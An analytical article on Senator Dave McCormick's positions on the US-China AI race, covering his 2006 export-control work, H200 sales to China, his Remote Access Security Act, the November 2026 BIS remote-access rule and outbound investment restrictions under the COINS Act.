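# Dave McCormick on the AI race with China, chip export controls and outbound investment

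## Why does McCormick call AI a race with China, and where does the view come from?

Dave McCormick is a Republican who has represented Pennsylvania in the United States Senate since January 2025. He grew up in the small town of Bloomsburg, graduated from West Point and served as a paratrooper in the Gulf War. According to his office's *Official Bio for U.S. Senator David H. McCormick* (2025), he then earned a doctorate in international relations at Princeton and rose to run FreeMarkets, a Pittsburgh technology company. From October 2005 to August 2006 he was the under secretary of commerce in charge of American export controls. He went on to hold posts at the White House and the Treasury, then spent many years at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, which did business in China and which he led as chief executive. He lost a Senate primary in 2022, published a book on competition with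 China in 2023 and won his seat in 2024. He now describes artificial intelligence as an "existential race" with China and wants to keep China from getting the best American chips.

### Export controls, chips and investment

Export controls require government permission, usually a license, to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, machine tools or encryption software. BIS lists the controlled items, decides which of them need a license for which country, and rules on the applications.

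The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had a weak legal basis for its export controls when McCormick ran it. The export statute had expired in 2001, and the president kept the regulations in force through emergency powers. BIS now draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) of 2018, which Congress passed as part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

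These rules matter for AI because developers need computing power, or compute, to train and run models. Training takes an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, which adjust the model's internal numbers a little at each step. Every answer the finished model gives takes further calculation. Most compute comes from advanced AI chips, which are powerful enough to train or run leading models and are therefore subject to US export controls. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan described American data centers that hold hundreds of thousands of these chips. Through remote access, a company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet.

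Outbound investment controls cover a separate channel, the money Americans invest in foreign companies. The United States has long screened foreign investment coming in. These controls apply to investment going out, banning some investments and requiring Americans to report others to the Treasury.

### The Commerce years

The Senate confirmed McCormick to an export post on October 7, 2005, and he started the following Tuesday with a staff of about 400, according to *City native begins service in export post* (Yeomans, 2005). He told Yeomans that the "old paradigm" was that security comes at the expense of trade, but that he saw the two as "part of the same objective." A month earlier, in his *Statement of David H. McCormick* (2005), he had told senators that "enhanced security and expanded trade" were complementary aims and that the country could not have one without the other.

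Richard Shelby, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was more concerned than some other senators. He cited a press report that the FBI had counted as many as 3,000 Chinese front companies in the United States trying to obtain sensitive technology illegally, and asked for an assurance that commercial interests would not win out. In his written reply, included in the committee's *Nominations of Keith E. Gottfried, Kim Kendrick, Keith A. Nelson* (2005), McCormick promised "the highest priority" to stopping illegal diversions of dual-use technology to China.

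His main attempt to satisfy both camps was a new rule on exports to China. He previewed it at a Washington think tank on June 9, 2006, in a speech titled *Win-Win High Technology Trade With China*, and BIS published the proposal on July 6 as *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006).

The proposal tightened controls on 47 categories of items on the BIS list that needed no license for China. BIS wanted to require one whenever the exporter knew that the goods were going to a military use. The proposal also loosened controls for "validated end-users," Chinese customers that the US government had vetted. Exporters could ship specified goods to these customers without applying for a license each time. To qualify, a customer needed a record of purely civilian use and had to let American officials inspect its premises. Exporters would file yearly reports, and a customer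 that broke the terms could be removed from the list.

The trade figures in the proposal give a sense of how permissive the existing system was. American companies exported about $41 billion of goods to China in 2005, and about $2.4 billion of that went out under license. BIS refused $12.5 million, or roughly half a percent of the value it approved. (Exporters presumably did not bother to apply for the most hopeless sales, so the figure understates what the rules prevented.)

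McCormick used chips to illustrate how the balance should work. In the June speech, he said American policy should help companies sell semiconductors to China for stereos or "a child's Game Boy, but not for advanced missile systems or submarines." He also wanted to spare some exporters, including sellers of chipmaking equipment, from applying for licenses on sales he said could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

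All of this depends on telling civilian customers from military ones. The Washington Times (2006), which interviewed McCormick a week after the proposal came out, reported that US intelligence officials believed Chinese industry drew no such line and that the same factories made refrigerators and missiles. McCormick put the burden on American exporters to prevent diversion and on Chinese importers to be open about how they used the goods. If inspectors found goods missing, that would be "a red flag." The government's own vetting was also in question, because GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found omissions in the watchlist BIS used to screen buyers and weaknesses in the screening itself. Commerce disputed the findings.

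Business groups criticized the rule from the opposite side. In December 2006 the National Foreign Trade Council and 23 other associations objected that it was unilateral and costly to comply with, according to NFTC's *Twenty-four Associations Urge Secretary of Commerce to Consider Costly Implications* (2006). McCormick had left for the National Security Council in August, according to the White House's *David H. McCormick*. BIS finished the rule in June 2007. In *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), it cut the 47 categories to 31, kept the program for vetted customers, and conceded that some European governments had said they would not adopt similar controls.

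In 2006, McCormick asked who was buying a chip and what for. Today he wants to deny "our most advanced tools" to China as a whole, and his Remote Access Security Act would extend the denial to chips that Chinese customers rent through the cloud. He is not calling for a ban on Game Boy chips, but for AI he has given up the idea that officials can sort good Chinese customers from bad ones. There is a decent case for giving it up, because the chips that train a shopping assistant can also train a model that picks military targets, and an inspector who finds them in the right building learns little about what they have been computing.

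### How the view hardened

In 2020, while running Bridgewater, McCormick published *Economic Might, National Security, and the Future of American Statecraft* in the *Texas National Security Review* with two colleagues from the firm (McCormick, Luftig and Cunningham, 2020). They argued that American security depends on American economic power, and that Washington had no clear plan for sustaining either. The paper contains much of McCormick's later argument about a race. They wrote that high-tech sectors are often "winner-take-all." In such sectors, a company that gets far enough ahead can seize the whole market, and a government that waits to respond with trade measures may be too late. Their main example was 5G, the mobile network technology in which the Chinese company Huawei was outpacing its competitors with heavy state subsidies. They judged that the United States still led in AI and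 quantum science, but that its leadership was "not guaranteed." Whoever led, they argued, would set the standards and gain an immense competitive advantage.

The article is much more cautious about export controls than McCormick is now. He and his colleagues welcomed ECRA, complained that Commerce had been slow to carry it out, and approved of a stern line on Huawei, including a plan to restrict its access to chips made with American equipment. But they wrote that controls alone "will remain insufficient." They worried that if the United States acted alone, American chip companies would lose a large market and some of the revenue that pays for research. China might lose little if foreign competitors kept selling to it. They wanted Washington to act with allies and to give the chip industry material support at home.

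McCormick kept that emphasis on building up American strength in his 2023 book, *Superpower in Peril*. In a 2023 Washington Examiner review, *David McCormick's Superpower in Peril offers a blueprint for out-competing China*, former National Security Council official Michael Allen summed up the book's approach with McCormick's line "Outcompete China, don't be China." McCormick called for research funding closer to Cold War levels, more skilled immigration, and a public-private fund that would supply cheap capital to companies in strategic sectors. He was wary of Washington picking winners, and thought the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, came too close to doing so. Allen admires the book and does not press McCormick on whether such a fund could avoid picking winners too.

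But his language about China had become harsher. On *Inside the ICE House*, a podcast of the New York Stock Exchange's parent company, he discussed the book and called China "an existential threat." He said leaders of both parties had wrongly bet that trade would make China more liberal at home and benign abroad. He blamed the conflict on China's leaders and their intentions, and said that Ray Dalio, Bridgewater's founder, attributed more of it to misunderstanding on both sides. McCormick still wanted a strategy that "confronts China but coexists with China."

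McCormick also said in that interview that he had seen the early signs as far back as 2005, and pointed to his speeches of the time. The 2006 speech partly supports this. He warned that China's declared military budget had grown by about 16 percent a year over a decade, faster than its economy, and complained of rampant piracy. But he gave the speech to argue that high-technology trade with China benefited both countries, and he hoped that China would act as a "responsible stakeholder" in the world system. He therefore shared much of the bet he later criticized. He did acknowledge on the podcast that he had not foreseen how successful China would become as a technological power.

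### The argument of July 2026

McCormick gave the fullest version of his case at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, on July 29, 2026. The text, which his office released as *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership in Major Address* (2026), also deals with workers, wealth, children and data centers, and favors light regulation of AI except where a model poses biological, cyber or nuclear risks. The passage on national security is short. Put as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly as follows:

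1. AI may be "the most transformative development in human history," and it is already transforming warfare.
2. If China wins the race for AI, it will gain "military, economic, and technological supremacy."
3. The United States cannot afford to let that happen.
4. So it must "out-innovate China while denying it our most advanced tools."

The first half of the conclusion follows. The second half also assumes that denial will hurt China more than it hurts the United States. McCormick and his co-authors gave reasons to doubt this in 2020, at least for controls that America imposes alone, and he did not return to them in the address. The assumption may well be true of AI chips, where the American position is strong, but he did not argue for it, even though the case for export controls depends on it.

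He spent far more of the speech on the first half. Winning takes more compute, he said, and more compute takes chips, data centers, workers to build them and energy to run them. He therefore wants permitting reform, since by his count $1.5 trillion of infrastructure investment is stuck waiting for permits, and he opposes moratoriums on data centers, such as the one New York had adopted two weeks earlier. He cited a figure that 74 percent of Pennsylvania voters would oppose an AI data center in their own community. He accepted that many of their complaints were fair and said that the industry had failed to earn people's trust. He argued that developers should pay for their own power and disclose their plans early.

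He also told his audience that Chinese and Russian outlets were warning Americans about data centers while Beijing cut power costs for its own. He argued that Americans should take notice when a rival tells them not to build what it is hurrying to build itself. This is a reasonable point about propaganda, but it has no bearing on whether a data center will raise a town's bills, which is presumably what the voters in his poll want to know. Pennsylvania also has a lot of money at stake. McCormick said that a summit he hosted in Pittsburgh in 2025 had produced announcements of $92 billion in new investment. His national argument also serves his state's interest, which gives him another reason to make it but doesn't make it wrong.

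### What would winning be?

McCormick did not define winning in the address. He said the prize was supremacy, but he did not name a capability that China must not reach first or a measure of who is ahead. He also did not say whether a lead of a few months would be enough, or whether the loser could catch up later. SCSP, a Washington group that studies technology competition and shares his worry, has been more specific. It describes losing as a world in which an authoritarian state controls digital infrastructure, dominates technology platforms and controls the production of critical technology. That kind of defeat would build up over years, through market share and supply chains.

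The right policy depends on what winning means. It could mean being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people across all intellectual work. If whoever gets there first can stay ahead, a few months might decide everything, and denying a rival compute could justify large sacrifices. Winning could also mean having the most companies, armies and foreign governments rely on your technology. In that case, controls that push customers toward Chinese suppliers could do real damage. Chan made a related point in his testimony. He wrote that the United States "would hold the decisive advantage" if everything came down to compute and the race to AGI, which is a big assumption.

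Several critics reject the picture of a race outright. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) attacks the idea of "a single finish line and a single victor" because the two countries are not converging on the same path. Klaassen and McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, criticize the "winner-takes-all" framing, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* argues more broadly that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning looks like. These objections weaken McCormick's second premise more than his conclusion. Someone who doesn't believe there is a finish line can still think it foolish to sell a military rival the best chips available. But the word "existential" becomes harder to defend, because a country that falls behind in a contest with no finish line can recover.

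A more suspicious reading is that the race framing served the companies promoting it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives promoted the framing while their companies won defense contracts. Alexandr Wang, then of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States; Scale received a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Such interests are a good reason to check these claims before repeating them, but they don't show that the claims are false, and McCormick was already writing about winner-take-all technologies in 2020, mostly with 5G in mind.

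### Where China stands at the end of 2026

The United States leads China in AI, but not by much. At a congressional hearing in 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator called compute "the single most important input to winning." At the same hearing, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said people used to put China's lag at about seven months. As of December 2026, the best publicly released Chinese models are still some months behind their American counterparts, and the leading American labs have stronger models that they have not released. A gap of that size gives McCormick grounds for urgency, but whether it justifies alarm depends on how much a few months are worth, a question he left open.

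Part of the reason the gap is not wider may be distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It picks up some of the stronger model's ability without paying for all the compute that went into it. McCormick urged the administration in July to keep cracking down on "industrial-scale distillation," though he offered no evidence about its extent. Some came six weeks later. On September 8 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on that scale, as The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*

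Sources disagree about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters (November 2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. If the official is right, chip controls leave Chinese developers a major way to catch up, because distilling a model takes far less compute than matching it from scratch.

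Some American companies use Chinese AI models, many of which are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run their trained parameters. In a report of November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees said that American startups and large companies were adopting them because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) listed Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the chairs' examples. These examples don't establish what share of the American market the models hold, but the chairs thought the trend serious enough to recommend barring the models from federal contract work. McCormick said in his July address that open-weight development should remain the default in the United States, but he did not mention American companies that build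 on Chinese models.

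## What would he do about advanced chips and cloud access?

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to China. McCormick, usually a close ally of Trump, objected the same week. "I'm not clear on why that is the right path for us," he told the journalist Matthew Continetti at the Aspen Institute, as Griffing reported in *‘I’m Concerned’*. The H200 is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump still wanted to keep from China, but it is far better than any chip Chinese companies can make in large numbers.

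### The case for selling

McCormick said he had discussed the sales with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "a number of times." He understood the argument to be that Chinese companies will keep depending on American chips if they can buy them. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei would then have fewer customers and less money to improve their products, so China would take longer to develop an industry that can do without Nvidia.

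He didn't believe it. He said China would do "everything in its power" to become independent whatever America sold it, so the exports seemed more likely to speed up its progress than to slow it. Feith, a former National Security Council official, made this argument more fully in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee in June (Feith 2026), pointing out that China had come to dominate batteries, solar power and electric vehicles without comparable American controls to provoke it.

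This is a good answer to the claim that export controls created China's wish for self-reliance, but a weaker answer to Nvidia's argument. Even if Beijing wants China to make its own chips, that could take longer if Chinese companies prefer to buy American ones.

Events since then have supported both sides' arguments. The Commerce Department set fairly restrictive licensing rules for the H200, and according to Feith, none of the chips had reached China by April 2026. He thought Chinese resistance might explain this as well as American discipline, since some officials in Beijing may want to force Chinese labs to rely on Huawei. If so, McCormick judged China's intentions correctly. But officials who reject H200s to protect Huawei presumably think the chips would hurt it, as Nvidia has been arguing.

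McCormick's objection was consistent with a position he had taken a month earlier. On November 6, 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Push for AI Chips Restrictions on China Heats Up in Senate*, 2025), Senators Chris Coons and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution on American leadership in AI, which McCormick and Amy Klobuchar cosponsored. According to WGMD's *Senators Coons and Cotton Lead Bipartisan Push to Protect U.S. Dominance*, the resolution applauded efforts to deny China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and called on the government to put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. It also favored exporting American chips, cloud services and models to allies.

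At Aspen, McCormick said he was also an original cosponsor of two bills that would "put brakes on" sales like these. Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren led the GAIN AI Act, and Pete Ricketts and Coons led the SAFE Chips Act.

### How far behind is Huawei?

The argument over the H200 depends a good deal on how many chips China can make itself. Feith told the committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The gap in production is larger. He cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that put American production in 2026 at the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips and Huawei's at between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1 to 2 percent as much.

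These are forecasts, and Feith cited them to argue for tighter controls. If they are roughly right, they support McCormick's case. Chinese AI companies complain openly that they cannot get enough chips, which suggests that Huawei can sell every good chip it makes. An H200 sold in China would then add to Chinese compute while taking little business from Huawei. Nvidia's argument would be stronger if Huawei's output grew so much that Huawei had to compete for customers.

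The announcement of the 2025 resolution went further, claiming that the United States has 43 to 120 times as much computing power as China. Dividing 6.89 million by 160,000 gives 43, so the range probably compares one year's chip output. It overstates the American lead in usable compute, because Chinese developers also smuggle in American chips and rent them abroad.

At the same hearing, Flynn (2026) presented industry's objections on behalf of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and AI labs. He said that about three-quarters of the American chip industry's 2023 sales were outside the United States, and that companies reinvest much of that revenue at home. He argued that when the United States restricts sales on its own, foreign competitors can take over the customers. He also asked Congress not to write technical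 limits into law, since it would have to guess years ahead how the technology will change. He preferred that Congress give BIS clear direction and more staff.

In 2020, McCormick and his Bridgewater colleagues raised the same worry about lost revenue. But the three-quarters figure covers every kind of chip and every foreign customer, so it is a poor guide to what Nvidia would lose by staying out of China. Flynn's best example of foreign competitors replacing American suppliers was chipmaking equipment, which companies in allied countries sell to Chinese buyers that American companies cannot serve. For AI chips, the obvious replacement is Huawei, which cannot make enough of them.

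### The Remote Access Security Act

McCormick's own bill deals with chips that never reach China. ECRA gives BIS power over exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. In each case an item moves, or its user or use changes. A company that rents chips over the internet receives only the results of its calculations. BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing capacity in this way fell outside its rules and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

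McCormick introduced the Remote Access Security Act on December 17, 2025 with Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. Cotton and Coons were the original cosponsors. McCormick said in his office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that "bad actors" could train AI models on American chips while BIS "has no authority to require a license." The bill would let BIS regulate the provision of remote access under ECRA and would extend the law's licensing, enforcement and penalty sections to cover it.

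The press release gives the example of a Chinese firm that wants to rent a cluster of advanced chips in an overseas data center. Commerce could make that deal subject to a license. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) attaches several conditions:

- The customer must be a "foreign person of concern." This means the government of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea, a person under the jurisdiction of one of those governments, or a company that is located or headquartered there or has its ultimate parent there. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore would count.
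- The customer must be outside the United States and must be using a cloud infrastructure service, which means renting servers, processors or storage to run its own software. Sending questions to a finished American model is a different kind of service, so the bill would not stop distillation.
- The chip must be on BIS's control list.
- The commerce secretary must determine that use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The examples include training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, running automated cyberattacks and conducting abusive surveillance.

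The last condition matters most. McCormick said the bill would ensure "equivalent scrutiny" for possessing a chip and for using it remotely when there are national security risks. But BIS can require a license to ship a listed chip without first finding that someone has used it dangerously, while the bill would require such a finding before BIS could control a rental. Read strictly, "has demonstrated" means BIS must wait for evidence of harm. A secretary who wanted to act could read it more loosely and point to what developers have already done with similar chips elsewhere.

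The bill would let BIS require licenses but not oblige it to, so a commerce secretary who did not want to act could do nothing. BIS would also decide how much computing power triggers a license and whether to approve applications. Commerce would have to keep Congress informed about planned rules, including their effect on American cloud companies, and publish a report within a year. The new power would expire after ten years.

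This discretion partly addresses Flynn's complaint about Congress acting as the regulator, since the bill sets no chip limits. It also means the bill could pass without Chinese companies losing access to any chips.

The companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act*, would give BIS considerably more room:

| | McCormick's Senate bill | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Those tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Any foreign person |
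| Type of access | Cloud infrastructure services | Any network connection |
| Items | Those on the control list | Any item under US export jurisdiction |
| Required finding | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk |
| Expiry | Ten years | None |

Cloud companies would worry less about McCormick's version, because it would exempt their customers in allied countries. The House version would let BIS act before anything had gone wrong.

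### Tencent's chips in Japan

Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, is not allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Barron's reported in December 2025 that Tencent had secured the use of 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, cited the report in a letter urging Senate leaders to pass McCormick's bill. If each chip counts as roughly one B300, the contract gave Tencent the equivalent of between a tenth and a quarter of Huawei's estimated AI chip output for 2026.

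The arrangement was legal. Datasection owned the chips and kept them outside China, Tencent rented time on them, and BIS did not regard the rental as an export.

BIS changed the rules on November 19, 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still does not require a license for the rental itself. It requires one for sending advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the center will provide a "significant volume" of compute, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. (The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.)

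The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's B200, a common Blackwell chip, performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so it scores about 36,000, and around 330 of them reach the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 would total about 45 times the threshold, and Datasection could not avoid the limit by dividing them among data centers that work as one.

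So a supplier that knowingly sent Datasection more chips for Tencent would now need a license. Datasection would also need one to keep serving Tencent with the chips it already has. The rule gives existing data centers 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS will judge applications case by case, so it could still approve the arrangement.

Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts to show a user. Without a license, Tencent could rent the chips to choose what WeChat users see, but not to train a leading AI model. Somebody would have to check which it was doing. McCormick faced a similar problem with his China rule in 2006.

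McCormick's bill would add to the BIS rule in three ways. First, it would cover chips inside the United States. The BIS rule applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The bill applies wherever the chip is, as long as the customer is abroad. Second, the bill would let BIS control rentals below the 12 million threshold. Third, it would give BIS a firmer legal basis for its controls, particularly for data centers that already serve Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster considers the bureau's claims about the legal status of those earlier arrangements "contestable."

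In other ways the rule is tougher than the bill. The rule requires no finding of demonstrated risk, and it covers indirect access, which the bill does not mention. The bill also applies only when the customer is somewhere "other than where the item is physically located." If that means a different country, Tencent might avoid the bill by having staff in Japan use chips located there. The bill would not repeal the rule, so BIS could use whichever power suited the case.

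A future administration could still withdraw the rule, because McCormick's bill leaves the decision to BIS. The Biden administration restricted remote access in its last days, and the Trump administration undid the restriction, as Feith told the committee.

Nvidia has also set its own limits. Earlier in November, it gave its overseas cloud partners a 51 percent non-Chinese quota, as Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026). That still leaves room for a lot of Chinese business.

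### Is the bill in the defense act?

The House passed its version of the bill on January 12, 2026. The Senate had sent McCormick's version to the Banking Committee, on which he sits. The measure's best chance of becoming law this year may be as part of the NDAA, the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 5, according to Ripon Advance's *Rounds cheers committee passage of 2027 NDAA* (2026).

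On December 5, Banks said that McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts had export control legislation "baked into that bill" (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). He did not name McCormick's measure, but he may have meant the Remote Access Security Act or one of the chip bills that McCormick only cosponsored. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes two provisions in a proposed package of amendments to the Senate bill. One would require security mechanisms that show whether chips have gone to countries of concern, and the other would ban exports of certain very powerful chips to those countries. Neither is McCormick's remote access measure. Banks's remark suggests that the package includes some McCormick proposal, but Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the bill.

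Banks's own measure in the NDAA is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which he introduced in April 2026. McCormick was not an original cosponsor. As introduced, the bill would require a license for each export of advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern, and forbid blanket approvals. Banks's office said in July that the NDAA version would put the administration's existing ban on the most advanced chips into law for 18 months. That ban covers Blackwells but not H200s, so the provision, as Banks's office described it, would not reverse the administration's decision to allow H200 sales, which McCormick objected to.

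### The Nvidia hearing

Huang was the only witness at the Banking Committee's hearing on export controls on December 3, 2026. He told the chairman, Tim Scott, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with the rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In his prepared statement, he said Nvidia had not knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them to China (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

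Scott also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security and asked why the government had let him.

Huang's admission about smuggling points to a large problem that the Remote Access Security Act would not address. Feith cited an estimate that, through 2025, smugglers had brought China as much compute as 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips would provide. The middle estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute China has. He gave no comparable figure for rentals, so it is hard to tell how much of China's supply McCormick's bill could cut off. A company that lost access to rented chips would also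 have more reason to buy smuggled ones, and stopping that would take inspections, prosecutions or the tracking that Flynn's members oppose.

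## How far would he restrict American investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors?

An American fund that buys a tenth of a Chinese AI company exports nothing, so BIS cannot block the deal by refusing an export license. The company gets money, and a good investor also provides introductions to customers, management advice and a name that attracts engineers. President Biden started American outbound investment controls with an executive order in August 2023. The order described these "intangible benefits" as part of the threat, according to the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

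### The rules he found in place

The Treasury's program took effect on January 2, 2025, the day before McCormick entered the Senate. It covers investments by Americans, and by foreign entities they control, in companies tied to China, Hong Kong or Macau that work on AI, chips or quantum computing. Covered deals include share purchases, some loans, joint ventures and new operations in China, according to the law firm Covington (2025). The Treasury bans only the deals it considers most dangerous.

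The program rested on Biden's order, so a later president could have withdrawn it. Congress had nearly enacted similar limits in December 2024. Semafor reported that Patrick McHenry, the Republican who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, opposed them throughout, and that they were dropped from a year-end spending bill when Republicans came under pressure to shorten it.

### The bill he cosponsored

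John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, tried again on March 13, 2025 with the FIGHT China Act (S. 1053), with Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada as the lead Democrat. The Congressional Record lists McCormick among 13 original cosponsors. Cornyn's earlier partners on the issue had included Bob Casey, the Pennsylvania Democrat whose seat McCormick had just won.

The bill would have let the Treasury ban investments in advanced chips, quantum computers, hypersonic materials and AI models trained with large amounts of compute. Americans would have had 14 days to report deals involving other chips and some less powerful AI systems. Cornyn told the Senate that he was not concerned about Starbucks opening more stores in China.

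Cornyn's version was also softer than the House's first draft, leaving further restrictions largely to the administration. Companies had complained privately about binding language, according to Semafor. McCormick's remote access bill similarly leaves the decision to officials.

The Senate added the FIGHT China Act to its defense bill in October 2025. In a joint release, Senator John Cornyn's office's *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues’ Outbound Investment Legislation to Counter China Passes Senate* (2025), McCormick said it would "immediately help block U.S. investment" from supporting China's military modernization. The final defense act contained a revised version, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which Trump signed on December 18. McCormick called it "commonsense legislation" in *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues’ Outbound Investment Measures Signed into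 Law* (2025). He said it would "help prevent U.S. investment from supporting the Chinese Communist Party's military modernization." (Cornyn had also introduced COINS as a separate bill the day before, and McCormick is not among the sponsors that US Congress' *Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (2025) lists.)

"Immediately" was too strong, because Congress gave the Treasury 450 days to write new rules and the old ones stayed in force meanwhile. Covington thought the law would change little for most investors in the near term. Early on, it mainly made the program harder for a future president to abolish, although, as Military.com's *COINS Act* (2026) noted, the law expires after seven years unless Congress renews it.

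McCormick did lead one bill, also with Cortez Masto, on investment from China rather than into it. *Senators McCormick and Cortez Masto Introduce Legislation to Protect the USMCA* (2025), from McCormick's office, describes a measure that would have American negotiators press Canada and Mexico to align their screening of Chinese investment with US screening.

### What the COINS Act changed

The law adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the three existing technologies. It also adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries. Covington expected adding these countries to have little effect, since sanctions already keep most American money out of them. Congress removed the FIGHT China Act's technical thresholds and left the Treasury to set them.

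An investor must report a deal within 30 days of completing it, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Congress exempted ordinary bank lending, payment processing, underwriting and small stakes in investment funds. It also authorized, but did not require, the president to sanction Chinese companies that work with the country's military or surveillance agencies. These sanctions would stop Americans from buying significant amounts of a company's shares or debt, whereas the FIGHT China Act would have allowed the president to freeze the company's property.

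The Treasury proposed its new rules on October 22, 2026. It added biotechnology and, on AI, went well beyond the bill McCormick had cosponsored. As WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains, the proposal would ban investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system. (The Treasury's draft uses the term "super intelligence system," because Trump renamed AI by executive order in September, according to Stan (2026), in *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*.)

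### Two stakes for one fund

Suppose an American venture fund wants to invest $5 million each in a private Chinese chip designer and a private Chinese AI developer.

For the chip designer, the rules in force use the same performance score as the new BIS rule on remote access. The Treasury bans the investment if the company designs a chip that scores 4,800 or more. A chip that scores 1,600 can also trigger the ban if it packs enough performance into a small area. A data center chip that performs 800 trillion eight-bit operations per second scores 6,400, so the fund couldn't invest. If the company designed only a camera chip that performs 10 trillion, the score would be 80, and the fund could buy the stake and report it.

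The Treasury bans investment in developers of AI systems intended for military use or mass surveillance. It also bans investment in any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, or 10²⁴ if the training data are mostly biological sequences. Below those limits, the fund must still report an investment in a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²³ operations, or that makes smaller systems for certain uses, such as hacking tools or the control of robots.

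| What the Chinese company makes | Rules in force | Treasury's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A data center chip that scores 6,400 | Banned | Banned |
| A camera chip that scores 80 | Reportable | Reportable |
| A chatbot trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations | Reportable | Banned |
| A shopping assistant trained with 10²² operations | Neither | Banned |

The chatbot row is close to a real case, DeepSeek's V3, a model released in December 2024 that alarmed much of Washington. DeepSeek said the model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. The usual rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, puts its training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold for a ban. On compute alone, an investor would have had to report a stake in DeepSeek.

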